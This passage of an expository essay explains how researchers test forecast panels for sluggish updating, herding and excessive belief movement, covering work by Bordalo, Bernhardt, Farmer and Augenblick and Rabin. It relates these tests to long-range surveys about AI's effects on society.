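The result changes when everybody sees the same signal. If all the members read a figure of 10 that justifies a forecast of only 4, but they over-react and forecast 6, the average is also 6, so the consensus over-reacts as much as its members do. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that this may be why the consensus is less sluggish for many interest rates, where forecasters can all watch the same market prices. A whole panel also sees the release of a striking AI model at once. An AI panel's average might therefore lag behind scattered evidence,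 such as what its members notice in their own workplaces, and overshoot after such a release.

### Doubts about the individual slopes

Reporting noise could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a forecaster believes 30 throughout and the outcome is 30, but she writes 35 by mistake. Her revision is 5 points too high and her error is −5, which looks like over-reaction. Such slips mostly cancel in an average of 40 people's forecasts, so the consensus slope hardly changes.

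To guard against this, Bordalo and colleagues compared each forecaster's revision for one quarter with her error for a different quarter. The slopes were still clearly negative. The comparison works if a slip in one answer does not affect the next, but it would not remove the effect of a good mood that raised all of a person's answers that day. The problem is probably worse in an AI survey that asks a machine-learning researcher about employment or elections than in a survey of economists who forecast growth for a living.

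Persistent optimism has the opposite effect. An optimist's forecasts start too high and come down as bad news arrives, but remain too high. Her revisions and errors are then both negative, which looks like under-reaction. When Bordalo and colleagues allowed for each forecaster's usual level of optimism, the number of series with negative slopes rose from 14 to 16.

Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, reports an objection by the economist Jeffrey Fuhrer. Fuhrer finds that the level of a forecaster's forecast predicts her error, and that the revision adds no predictive power. If so, a negative slope need not mean that she responded too strongly to news. Fuhrer argues that individuals respond too weakly.

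According to the survey's documentation, newcomers before 1990 may have received the identification numbers of people who had left. If a number passed directly from one person to another, the difference between their opinions would appear in the data as one person's revision. Clements therefore uses only surveys from late 1990 onwards, while some of Bordalo and colleagues' series begin in 1968. Bordalo and colleagues also use Blue Chip data, which begin in the 1980s or later and name the institutions. The individual slopes for long-term corporate bond rates are negative there too, so reused numbers are unlikely to explain all the negative slopes.

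These disputes are possible only because the surveys release individual answers. The means in the first table (3.3, then 5.6, then 7.0) could also come from 27 people who all gave exactly those three answers. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the forecast now. After one wave in the panel where people jump, a reader can see that all nine members who revised went to 10, and can guess where the others will go. If everyone had moved gradually instead, all 27 answers would be 3.3 at that point, still far from 10.

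A panel that publishes only its mean or median hides this difference. To reveal it, the organisers need to give each member a permanent ID and publish every answer, including unchanged ones. Members can remain anonymous, as they do in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

### Herding and its opposite

The panel's average might also creep because its members know the news justifies 10 but do not want to stray too far from the last published average. If each of them moves a third of the way from that average towards 10 in each round, the mean again goes to 3.3, 5.6 and 7.0. The equation is the same as for sticky information, except that $\lambda$ now measures how strongly forecasters are drawn to the published average.

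*Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) describes several reasons why forecasters might do this. In some theories, analysts stay close to the consensus to look competent. Others predict the reverse, at least for junior analysts, who exaggerate whatever is distinctive in their forecasts to appear talented and become more cautious once they have a reputation to protect. Following other people can also be rational because they probably know something, but that is learning rather than herding.

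Convergence alone does not show that forecasters are herding. In January, five analysts who never see one another's forecasts might predict annual earnings for a company ranging from 6 to 14 cents a share. By November the company has published results for the first three quarters, and all five predict about 10 cents. Their forecasts have converged because they all read the same results.

A test by Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) gets round this by asking which side of the outcome each forecast falls on. An analyst's honest best estimate should be too high about as often as it is too low. This should hold whether or not it is above the consensus, since she already knew the consensus when she made it. Suppose the consensus is 10 and she privately believes 12. If she herds and publishes 11, the outcome will be above her forecast more than half of the time. If she exaggerates and publishes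 14, it will be below her forecast more than half of the time. The test statistic averages two probabilities, where $F$ is her forecast, $C$ the consensus just before it and $A$ the outcome:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Pr(F > A \mid F > C) + \Pr(F < A \mid F < C)\big]$$

Honest forecasts give an $S$ of 0.5, herding gives less and exaggeration gives more.

Averaging the two probabilities keeps common shocks from distorting the test. If an unexpected boom raises every company's earnings, forecasts above the consensus may turn out too high only 30% of the time and forecasts below it too low 70% of the time, but the average is still 50%. Shared information does not distort the result either, because honest forecasts based on the same accounts are still as likely to be too high as too low.

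Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to American analysts' earnings forecasts between 1989 and 2001 and found strong evidence that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Naujoks and colleagues found the same in Germany between 1994 and 2005, with an $S$ of about 0.6. Analysts exaggerated more for companies that more analysts followed. They did so even in forecasts for the Neuer Markt, the German stock-market segment for young technology companies, during the bubble around 2000, when popular opinion held that analysts were copying one another.

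An analyst can produce an $S$ above 0.5 without exaggerating deliberately. This happens if she honestly puts too much weight on her own research, which fits the over-reaction that Bordalo and colleagues found. It also happens if she makes careless mistakes, because a forecast that is too high by accident is likely to be above both the consensus and the outcome.

Whether currency forecasters appear to herd depends heavily on the test. Allayioti and Garratt's *Herding in the foreign exchange market* covers forecasts for nine currencies between 1995 and 2024, with about 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. One test, which checks whether people above the consensus lower their next forecast and people below it raise theirs, suggested herding in 86% of cases. That fell to 44% with an older consensus, which forecasters were more likely to have seen. A test based on forecast errors, like that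 of Bernhardt and colleagues, found herding in 18% of cases, exaggeration in 31% and neither in 51%.

Noise can account for much of the difference. A forecaster who believes 30, like the rest of the panel, might write 40 by mistake one month and then 30 the next. Her belief hasn't changed, but she seems to have moved back toward the consensus. Allayioti and Garratt conclude that differences of opinion, noise and over-reaction explain their data better than herding does.

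Some forecasters do seem to herd. *Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2010) found that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's buy or sell recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves towards it. Jegadeesh and Kim infer that investors know analysts tend to herd and pay more attention to those who break away. *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises* (Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz, 2012) found exaggeration in most industrial economies, but herding in a set of emerging economies and when forecasts were especially uncertain. Long-range AI forecasts are extremely uncertain, so the results for American earnings may be a poor guide to them. The test of Bernhardt and colleagues also needs outcomes, so nobody can yet apply it to forecasts for 2040.

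### When panellists see each other's answers

Some surveys encourage their members to influence one another. The RAND Corporation developed one such method, the Delphi survey, after the Second World War. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and sometimes the reasons for them, and then answer again. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reports that in RAND's early experiments the answers usually converged strongly, mostly between the first and second rounds. Where the experimenters could check the answers, accuracy rose from round to round.

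This convergence need not move the group's median. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the median, it stays where it was. For it to become more accurate, the members who are closer to the truth must move less than the others. There is some evidence that they do, since how far people moved between the first two rounds depended on their distance from the true answer as well as from the group's median.

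The mean is less stable than the median. If four panellists answer 10, 10, 10 and 70, their mean is 25. If the last panellist then moves halfway to the median, to 40, the mean falls to 17.5, although nobody has learned anything about the subject. The mean in an AI survey could drift in the same way if a few people with very high forecasts saw how unusual their answers were and revised them.

The feedback panellists see affects how they revise their answers. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, gave two groups 20 general-knowledge questions and let them revise their answers after feedback. Showing people the percentile of their own answers within the group was no better than showing them the group's median and quartiles. But adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles significantly improved accuracy and led people to change more of their answers.

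Seeing other forecasters' reasons may also help more than seeing only their numbers. In one experiment, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but only the first group's changes improved accuracy. However, *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites a later experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments.

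*Improving deliberation* reports that a review by Rowe and Wright found Delphi groups superior in 12 of 14 studies to simply averaging the answers of people who never interact. That is encouraging for questions whose answers somebody in the group roughly knows. It is much weaker evidence for questions about AI's effects in 2040, because it is far from clear that the people who stick to their answers know more.

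Seeing other people's forecasts can make individual forecasts more accurate on average but the consensus less accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* found this in a study of forecasts for 1,317 quarterly earnings announcements by 471 companies between 2012 and 2014. Users who had looked at other people's forecasts gave less weight to their own information, and their revisions showed momentum.

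For example, suppose the truth is 10 and three people privately estimate 6, 10 and 14. Their average error is 2.7, but their mean is exactly right. Now suppose they publish in turn, each going halfway from her own estimate to the average of the forecasts already published. They publish 6, 8 and 10.5. Their average error falls to 2.2, but the mean is now about 8.2, because the first person's error affects all three forecasts.

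Organisers can measure how much their feedback changes members' forecasts by showing the previous wave's results to a random half of the panel. Both halves are exposed to the same news, so any systematic difference between their revisions comes from the feedback. Organisers can also collect each member's answer before revealing the others' and publish these first answers separately, as a record of members' independent views.

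## Interest rates and growth: when rational learning looks like slow updating

Averaging does not explain every slow forecast. From 1981 to 2019, forecasters in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters repeatedly overestimated future interest rates on three-month Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government). Four quarters ahead, the panel's mean forecast was too high by an average of 0.70 percentage points, and individual forecasts were too high by an average of 0.68 points. These people forecast for a living, and anyone can look up the current rate, so they are unlikely to have simply missed the news.

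*Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) offers another explanation. The standard tests assume that forecasters know the process that generates the data, but nobody does. Forecasters who are still learning how a series behaves over decades can err in the same direction for years, even if they update correctly on every new figure. This is the main objection to using the tests on slow social change, where the long run is what forecasters know least about.

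### A correct updater who started too low

Suppose a survey asks a forecaster every year how fast an economy will grow in 2040. Growth varies a lot around a long-run rate, which she has to estimate. She starts at 1%, but the true rate is 3% and happens to stay there. After each year's figure, she moves 30% of the way towards it. Since the figures average 3%, she closes 30% of the gap each year on average:

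| Year | Estimate before | Gap | Average revision | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.42 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.31 |

She looks slow to accept the news. The economy has been growing at 3% since before her first forecast, so her forecasts rose because she learned more about it, not because growth sped up.

She can't jump straight to 3% because she doesn't know whether the first figure reflects the long-run rate or a lucky year. Suppose the standard deviation of her prior (her initial beliefs about the long-run rate) is 2 points, and growth in a single year typically differs from that rate by about 3.06 points. The variances are then $V = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 9.33$. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule gives the new figure a weight of

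$$K = \frac{V}{V+\sigma^2} = \frac{4}{4+9.33} = 0.30$$

Of all the histories she considered possible in which the first figure is 3%, some have a true rate of 3% or more, and others have a true rate of 1% or less and a good year. If her prior is right, the true rates in these histories average 1.6%, which is her new estimate, and her next revision is as likely to be downwards as upwards. The table shows one of these histories, in which her estimate will tend to keep rising, but she can't know that she is in it.

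Averaging over true rates drawn from her prior removes the pattern. A true rate of −1% was as likely as 3%, and it would have produced average revisions of −0.60, −0.42 and −0.29, so the average revision is zero in every year. That alone does not get rid of momentum, because rises follow rises in one case and falls follow falls in the other. Luck cancels it. A lucky year pushes her estimate too high, and later figures tend to bring it down again. Averaged over both true rates and luck, the product of her first two revisions is

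$$E[R_1R_2] = K^2\big[(1-K)V - K\sigma^2\big]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the error in her initial belief, and the second from luck. Here they are 0.7 × 4 and 0.3 × 9.33, both 2.8, so they cancel and the average product is zero. The martingale property holds on average over all the histories in her prior, but she observes only one of them.

Lewellen and Shanken's *Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency* derives the same split for investors who have to learn how large a company's dividends are on average. The investors expect no change in the share price, but anyone who knew the true average could predict which way the price would move. The paper also shows that a constant weight makes sense if the long-run rate may shift from year to year, in this example typically by about 1.1 points. If the forecaster were sure that the rate was fixed, each new figure would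 count for less than the last, and her average revisions would be 0.60, 0.32 and 0.20.

### Forty years of interest rates

Farmer and colleagues asked whether this kind of learning could account for the Treasury bill forecasts. Their simulated forecasters treat the bill rate $y_t$ as the sum of two parts that they cannot observe separately:

$$y_t = \mu_t + x_t$$

The first part, $\mu_t$, is the normal level of interest rates, and shocks to it are permanent. The second part, $x_t$, is a temporary departure from that level, and a fraction $\rho$ of it carries over from each quarter to the next. The forecasters don't know $\rho$ or how much of a typical surprise is permanent.

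A wrong value of $\rho$ leads to errors in the same direction. Suppose the bill rate has fallen to 3% and a forecaster thinks 6% is normal. If she believes $\rho$ is 0.76, she expects only a third of the gap to remain after four quarters, so she predicts 5.0%. If she believes it is 0.95, she predicts 3.6%. Real forecasters behaved more like the first case, and kept predicting a rise when rates fell in 1985–1987, 1991–1993 and 2001–2003.

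The simulated forecasters begin in 1951, when the Federal Reserve regained its independence from the Treasury, and use Bayes' rule to update on the bill rate alone. Farmer and colleagues searched for the prior that best reproduced the patterns in the real data. In that prior, $\rho$ is about 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the permanent share of surprises is about 9%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. They argue that this prior was reasonable in 1951. America had been on a gold or silver standard for most of its history, and the yield on British government bonds had not gone above 6% since records began in 1727. Forecasters in 1951 had never seen anything like the rise in rates that lasted until the early 1980s or the long fall that followed.

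They also tried two priors they had not fitted to the patterns. One is very loose, and the other approximates what the simulated forecasters believed by 2019, after seeing all the data.

| Measure | Real data | Fitted prior | Loose prior | Hindsight prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, four quarters ahead | −0.70 | −0.51 | −0.35 | −0.43 |
| Slope of each error on the previous one, one quarter ahead | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
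| Slope of error on latest revision, three quarters ahead | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Slope for ten-year bond yields | −2.75 | −2.55 | −16.71 | −1.09 |

The last row concerns bond traders. Ten-year yields tended to fall after they were well above the bill rate. If traders had known how short-term rates behaved and wanted only a constant premium for risk, yields would have tended to rise, and the slope would have been 1.

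The fitted prior does well on every row, but Farmer and colleagues chose it for that purpose, so its performance shouldn't count as an independent success.

The other two columns are more informative. Both priors reproduce the momentum, and even forecasters who started in 1951 with the beliefs of 2019 would have overestimated the bill rate on average. Much of the pattern therefore seems to come from the history of rates, which had one long rise and then one long fall. However, only the fitted prior comes close to the bond yields.

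The loose prior would not have helped the forecasters much either. Its errors were almost the same size as the fitted prior's, and both were about 3% smaller than the real survey's.

### Growth forecasts that went wrong both ways

The second case is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress. Its growth forecasts from 1976 to 2019 had no significant bias overall, but they missed in the same direction for years at a time. Growth was higher than forecast for several years in the late 1990s and lower than forecast for several years after the 2008 recession.

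The long-range forecasts were a poor guide to whether growth would be high or low. In a regression of actual growth on the forecast, the slope should be 1. It was 0.94 one year ahead and 0.03 three years ahead. Four years ahead it was −0.42, so high forecasts tended to precede low growth.

Here the simulated forecasters have to judge how much of the output lost in a recession is permanently lost. If they think most of it will come back, they predict unusually fast growth while the economy catches up, as the CBO did after 2008. The model gives slopes of 0.84, 0.34 and −0.38 at the same three horizons. It matches the CBO's average error less well, overestimating growth two years ahead by 1.65 points, compared with 0.27 for the CBO.

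Forecasters revised their bill rate forecasts too little, but the CBO revised its growth forecasts for four and five years ahead too much. Inertia alone cannot explain both errors, but learning from a mistaken prior can produce either one.

### Whether the defence can excuse anything

That flexibility also weakens the argument. Farmer and colleagues simulated 500 histories of 275 quarters for each of three priors. When the prior was centred on the truth, the slope of errors on revisions was about zero. When the prior understated persistence, the slope was between 0.18 and 0.41, and the forecasters were still well short of the truth after almost 70 years. When it overstated persistence, the slope was about −0.5. Anyone free to choose the prior after seeing the data can therefore explain either momentum or reversal in a single series as rational learning.

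Economists have used the idea widely. Pastor and Veronesi (2009) survey learning-based explanations for share-price bubbles, trading volume and flows into mutual funds, among other things. In *Competing Theories of Financial Anomalies*, Brav and Heaton (2002) compared such explanations with ones based on irrational investors and found the two hard to tell apart because their mathematics and predictions are so similar.

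The defence fails where forecasters can learn quickly from the data, as with daily temperatures or any other pattern that repeats often. It also has to explain several patterns with one prior. The interest-rate model had only four adjustable numbers to match more than twenty regression slopes and averages, though many of these measure nearly the same thing. But Farmer and colleagues note that learning could go on for centuries if the process itself changes now and then. Slow social change may well be such a process.

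A newer study supports part of their account and casts doubt on another part. In *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025) examined individual Blue Chip forecasts from 1998 to 2016, some for as far as 11 years ahead. Forecasters often revised their long-run views in response to news about several parts of the economy at once. This fits people who are trying to separate a slow trend from passing fluctuations, but it does not fit a model in which they learn about interest rates only from past interest rates. People who use more evidence than that might also learn faster.

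Crump and colleagues also do not assume that forecasters are rational. In their model, how quickly each forecaster revises depends on how much noise and lasting change they believe there is. Those beliefs may be wrong, so a panel can be learning about the long run but doing so too slowly.

### Telling learning from inertia

One check is to compare the speed of revision with the noise in the data. The forecaster in the example was right to give each figure a weight of 30% because growth was erratic. If growth had typically strayed only 1 point from its long-run rate, the right weight would have been 4/(4+1), or 80%. A first figure of 3% should then have moved her from 1% to 2.6%, and moving only to 1.6% would have been inertia.

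This check requires knowing her prior, which researchers can ask for before the data arrive. Her prior implies an 80% range of −1.6% to 3.6%, so a true rate of 3% is unremarkable. If she had given an 80% range of 0.5% to 1.5%, the same rate would suggest she was overconfident. Researchers could also ask her in advance how she would revise her forecast if next year's growth were 3%, then compare her answer with her actual revision.

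Testing many unrelated questions also helps, because each has its own true trend. If a panel's priors are about as wide as they should be, momentum on questions where it started far from the truth will be offset by reversals on questions where it started close. Momentum that remains on average across the questions suggests inertia or priors that are too narrow. Lewellen and Shanken find the same pattern for investors, whose forecast errors show momentum when average dividends vary more than investors believe and reversals when dividends vary less. Nordhaus's 51 tests were not all unrelated, because the same oil shocks affected many of them.

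Questions about AI have the same problem. A panel that underestimated how fast AI improves would revise nearly all of its answers upwards for years, even if it learned at the right speed. Asking the same people about unrelated slow trends, such as birth rates or the price of solar panels, would better show how quickly they usually learn.

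## Geopolitical forecasters and job seekers: testing whether beliefs move too much

Forecasters can also change their minds too much. Suppose an expert puts the chance that AI will handle most of a ministry's casework in 2040 at 30%, then at 45%, 35%, 50% and 40% in the next four waves. She has moved by 10 or 15 points each time, but she is less certain than when she began because her forecast is now closer to 50%. Augenblick and Rabin devised a test for this pattern, based on the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain.

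The test compares belief movement with uncertainty reduction. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a stated probability, here 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.065. Uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the stated probability. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and zero when $p$ is 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in uncertainty between the first and the last stated probability. The expert's uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.24, so her uncertainty reduction is −0.03. Excess movement is belief movement minus uncertainty reduction, here 0.095. A rational forecaster's excess movement is zero on average.

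### Why movement and learning should balance

Two coin tosses illustrate this balance. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%. Half the time, the first coin lands tails and the probability drops to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. Otherwise, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125 in both cases. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty (0.25 × 0.75).

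The general proof needs only one revision. If a forecaster moves from $p$ to $q$, multiplying out the brackets shows that

$$(q-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - q(1-q)\big] = (1-2p)(q-p)$$

The left side is the excess movement of that revision. On the right, she already knows $p$ before the news arrives, so $1-2p$ is a fixed number, and a rational forecaster's expected revision, $q-p$, is zero. The expected product is therefore zero as well. Adding up the revisions gives

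$$M - R = \sum_t (1-2p_t)(p_{t+1}-p_t)$$

where $M$ is belief movement, $R$ is uncertainty reduction and $p_t$ is the probability before each revision. The expert's four revisions contribute 0.060, −0.010, 0.045 and 0, which again makes 0.095.

The proof doesn't depend on the outcome, so the equality holds over any window. For a question about 2040, researchers can compare a panel's movement between 2026 and 2030 with the fall in its uncertainty over the same years. The survey waves can be spaced in any way, but if forecasters choose when to report, perhaps mostly after good news, the equality is guaranteed only once researchers add the final outcome to the record.

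The factor $1-2p$ is positive below 50% and negative above it. Revisions towards 50% therefore add to excess movement and revisions away from it subtract, so the test detects a general tendency to drift back to 50%. A revision that starts at exactly 50% contributes zero, so forecasters who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass the test even though their revisions were predictable.

### Why one path proves little

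The same arithmetic gives odd results for forecasters who drift slowly:

| Path | Belief movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 45, 35, 50, 40% | 0.065 | −0.030 | 0.095 |
| 30% down to 10%, one point at a time | 0.002 | 0.120 | −0.118 |
| 10% up to 30%, one point at a time | 0.002 | −0.120 | 0.122 |

The two slow forecasters behave alike, but the one heading away from 50% seems to move far too little, while the one heading towards it has the largest excess of all. Asking about the opposite event wouldn't change this, because a rise from 10% to 30% is also a fall from 90% to 70%, and the excess is the same. Many questions about AI's effects on society start at low probabilities. A panel that gradually raised those probabilities would fail the test for excessive movement even if it was revising too slowly.

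If forecasters are rational, their drifts towards 50% and away from it should balance over many questions, though not necessarily on any single question. To detect momentum in these drifts, researchers also need to regress each revision on the one before it.

A single series of forecasts can be judged irrational for moving too much only if its swings are extreme. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer has an expected movement, the sum of squared changes in belief, of 0.25. Since movement is never negative, it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin lower that threshold to 2.69, then to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true threshold is near 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take 131 revisions of ten percentage points each. There is no corresponding threshold for too little movement, because a rational forecaster may approach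 certainty in tiny steps, for example as a politician keeps avoiding gaffes.

With many revisions, an ordinary test of averages is far more sensitive. If $\bar X$ is the average excess movement per revision across $N$ revisions and $s$ is its standard deviation, then

$$Z = \frac{\bar X}{s/\sqrt{N}}$$

is approximately normal for rational forecasters, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The ratio of average movement to average uncertainty reduction is easier to interpret. It should be 1, and a ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. From simulations, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when total movement is at least 3. A panel whose revisions are typically ten points reaches that with 300 revisions. If they are typically three points, it needs over 3,300. Shared news would raise these numbers, as it does in the autocorrelation test.

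For forecasts of quantities, such as AI's share of work hours, the expected movement (the sum of squared revisions) should equal the expected fall in the variance that the forecaster perceives. Testing this requires a survey that asks people how uncertain they are as well as what they expect. If the survey asks only what they expect, it gives only an upper limit on the expected movement. For someone who expects a share of 38%, the squared revisions should add up, on average, to no more than 0.38 × 0.62, or about 0.24.

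### Which mistakes push the balance which way

Suppose a forecaster rightly gives an event a 20% chance and then receives a report that is correct 80% of the time. A favourable report will arrive in 32% of cases. The table shows what she would say if she were rational, and if she gave half or double the proper weight to the report or to her starting belief:

| Way of updating | After a favourable report | After an unfavourable report | Average | Excess movement |
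|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 50% | 5.9% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Report counts double | 80% | 1.5% | 26.6% | 0.040 |
| Starting belief counts half | 67% | 11% | 28.9% | 0.053 |
| Report counts half | 33% | 11% | 18.2% | −0.011 |
| Starting belief counts double | 20% | 1.5% | 7.4% | −0.075 |

Excess movement can come from over-reaction to news or from neglect of what one already knew, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Too little movement can come from under-reaction or from a form of confirmation bias in which people exaggerate the evidence for what they already believe. In either case, the direction of the result can't distinguish between the two causes, but its size may offer a hint. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people who gave news 25% too much weight had a ratio of 1.27, while people who gave their earlier beliefs 25% too little weight had a ratio of 2.44 because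 they kept forgetting what they had learned.

The test detects these particular mistakes better than a test of revision autocorrelation does. In simulations with 100 paths, it caught mild under-reaction 63% of the time, compared with 14% for the autocorrelation test. The autocorrelation test may do better when people over-react and correct themselves at the next revision. It also has to account for the fact that probabilities hardly move once they are close to 0% or 100%. A version that ignored this rejected rational forecasters in 67% of simulations. Neither test was good at detecting a mistaken starting belief. When people began at 60% although the right answer was 50%, each test rejected them only about 6% of the time, little more than it would reject rational people by chance.

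### Forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three datasets. The first contains 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 people gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Researchers had recruited the forecasters through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, and paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. Movement in their forecasts was 20% greater than uncertainty reduction, a difference more than four standard errors from zero, and 64% of the forecasters had excess movement.

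That calculation includes the final outcomes, which a panel on 2040 would not yet have. Without them, the ratio was 1.32. The average excess was smaller, but the forecasters had resolved much less of their uncertainty before the outcomes were known.

People whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half. Among those who gave an above-average number of answers, the correlation between the two halves was 0.71. Augenblick and Rabin interpret this as a stable trait, but habitual carelessness in filling in forms could also produce the correlation.

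The second data set comes from FanGraphs, a website whose algorithm estimates each baseball team's chance of winning during a game. Across 11,753 games the algorithm's ratio was 0.93, so its estimates moved slightly too little. It apparently looks up how often teams won from similar positions in the past, and the game may have changed since then. Such a method can be well calibrated (teams given a 70% chance win 70% of the time) and still fail the test. A forecaster who remembered only the latest news could also be perfectly calibrated, yet her probabilities would keep swinging back and forth.

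The third set covers bets on 286,257 sporting events on Betfair, a British exchange. The ratio was 1.05, and it fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades. Individual forecasters' beliefs may therefore swing more than the odds in a market that combines many people's bets. But the three data sets cover different events, so the comparison is rough.

### Taking out the noise

Careless answers also look like excessive movement. Suppose a person's answer is her true belief plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, unrelated to her belief and to her other errors. Every change between two answers contains two errors, one at each end, so noise adds $2\sigma^2$ to the expected squared change. It distorts the measured uncertainty too, but equally at both ends, so that part cancels. Excess movement is too high by $2\sigma^2$ per revision. (If the noise varies over time, it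 is too high by twice the variance of the earlier answer's error.)

Noise in forecasters' answers can badly distort the test when they are learning little. If a rational forecaster's real revisions and the errors in her answers are both typically 5 points, her real movement averages 0.0025 per revision. Noise adds another 0.005, so she appears to move three times as much as she should.

For the geopolitical forecasters, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that noise alone would need a standard deviation of about 8 points on average, and 13 points for beliefs near 50%, to explain the excess movement. They find noise that large implausible, but it may be less so in an AI survey, where someone might work out an answer about 2040 from scratch each time. Rounding seems to matter less. In one simulation, rounding to the nearest 5% left the ratio at 1.00 and rounding to the nearest 10% raised it to 1.09,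 though the effect varies with circumstances.

With three or more answers per person, it is possible to correct for this noise. If someone writes 5 points too much in one wave, the revision into that wave is 5 points too high and the revision out of it is 5 points too low. Noise therefore makes the product of successive revisions negative, averaging $-\sigma^2$, which also lowers revision autocorrelation. Multiplying the average product by −2 gives an estimate of the $2\sigma^2$ to subtract. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this correction on a simulated rational updater with noisy answers. The updater's apparent excess movement fell from 0.0241 to −0.0013, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers developed the correction to study how language models revise their beliefs when choosing chemistry and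 biology experiments, and found that the models over-reacted to new data even after the correction.

In the path that began this section, each pair of successive revisions has a product of −0.015. The correction is then 0.03 per revision, or 0.12 for all four, which is larger than the excess of 0.095. The expert may have believed about 40% throughout and written it down with errors of about 12 points. Three products are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows how easily noise can be mistaken for beliefs that move too much.

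The correction assumes that true revisions are uncorrelated. Someone who over-reacts and then corrects herself also produces negative products of successive revisions, so the subtraction removes genuine over-reaction along with the noise. Momentum has the opposite effect and hides some of the noise. Measuring the noise separately is safer. Augenblick and Lazarus estimated it for stock-index options from price changes within the day, and still found more movement than plausible attitudes to risk could explain. An AI survey could ask some panellists the same question twice within a few days, when there has been little news. Half the average squared difference between the two answers estimates $\sigma^2$, provided people don't just repeat the answer they remember.

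### A fivefold excess

Ordinary Americans' beliefs about their future pay move more, relative to the uncertainty they resolve, than the geopolitical forecasters' beliefs do. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) uses a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that interviews people up to three times, four months apart. Respondents think of the best job offer they might get in the next four months and give the probability that its salary will fall into each of six ranges. Among 2,456 people, movement summed over the six ranges averaged 0.936 and uncertainty reduction averaged 0.181, a ratio of 518%. Merging the six ranges into two raised the ratio to 566%, so the number of ranges does not explain the excess movement.

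Brown and Chan then asked how much misreporting would be needed to produce such a figure if everyone were rational. In their simulations, people had to misstate their first answers by a total of 116 percentage points across the six ranges, out of a possible 200. For example, someone who believed that one range had a 70% chance would have had to write 12% and move the other 58 points to the other ranges. A smaller average misstatement would be enough if some people were much more careless than others, but noise alone still seems an unlikely explanation.

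Over-reaction is not the only remaining explanation. Most respondents had jobs and were not looking for another, so the question was largely hypothetical for them. The question also has a rolling horizon, so the test works only if a person's prospects stay the same from one survey to the next. Brown and Chan found no significant change in the average offer, but only 282 people had reported offers in more than one survey, and an average can stay the same while individual prospects rise and fall.

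Mistaken starting beliefs could also cause excess movement. If people put the chance of an event at 70% when it is really 50%, and then learn the answer, their average excess movement is 0.08 even though they update perfectly. Many respondents' first answers seem to have been far too narrow. One respondent gave no chance of an offer above $33,000, then in the next survey gave a 90% chance of one above $36,000. Between 22% and 37% of observations contained a jump from zero to likely, depending on the definition of likely. Experts who have never thought in detail about AI's role in a particular institution might answer similarly.

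### Minor news and major results

The studies so far treat moving one's beliefs too much or too little as a personal habit. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that the same person does both, depending on how informative the news is. People can usually tell which way news should move their beliefs but are unsure how far. If they hedge by treating all news as moderately informative, they will over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence.

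In the first experiment, 500 people looked at one card from one of two decks. The green deck had more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck had the reverse. After seeing a spade, participants gave the probability that it came from the green deck. When the green deck was 90% spades and the purple deck 10%, the right answer was 90%, and people tended to give a lower number. When the decks were nearly identical, their answers were too high, and they treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. Earlier experiments of this kind had never used a card that justified a probability below 60%, which may be why psychologists had concluded that people generally under-react.

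In a second experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated how likely a team was to win after various events in a game. They over-reacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and under-reacted to baskets in the fourth quarter, which can decide the game.

Nobody knows how informative each piece of news is in a real market, so Augenblick and colleagues used the time left until the outcome as a proxy. Today's news is usually much more informative about tomorrow's share prices than about prices in three months. They compared movement with uncertainty reduction in bets on about 260,000 sporting events and in some 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Movement was generally too large early on and too small near the end. For the options, the excess disappeared or reversed in roughly the last two weeks before expiry.

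An earlier draft makes it possible to work out what this would mean for a forecast about AI. There, Augenblick and colleagues measure the strength of a piece of news, $S$, by how much it should change the log-odds, and estimate that people in the card experiment behaved on average as if its strength were
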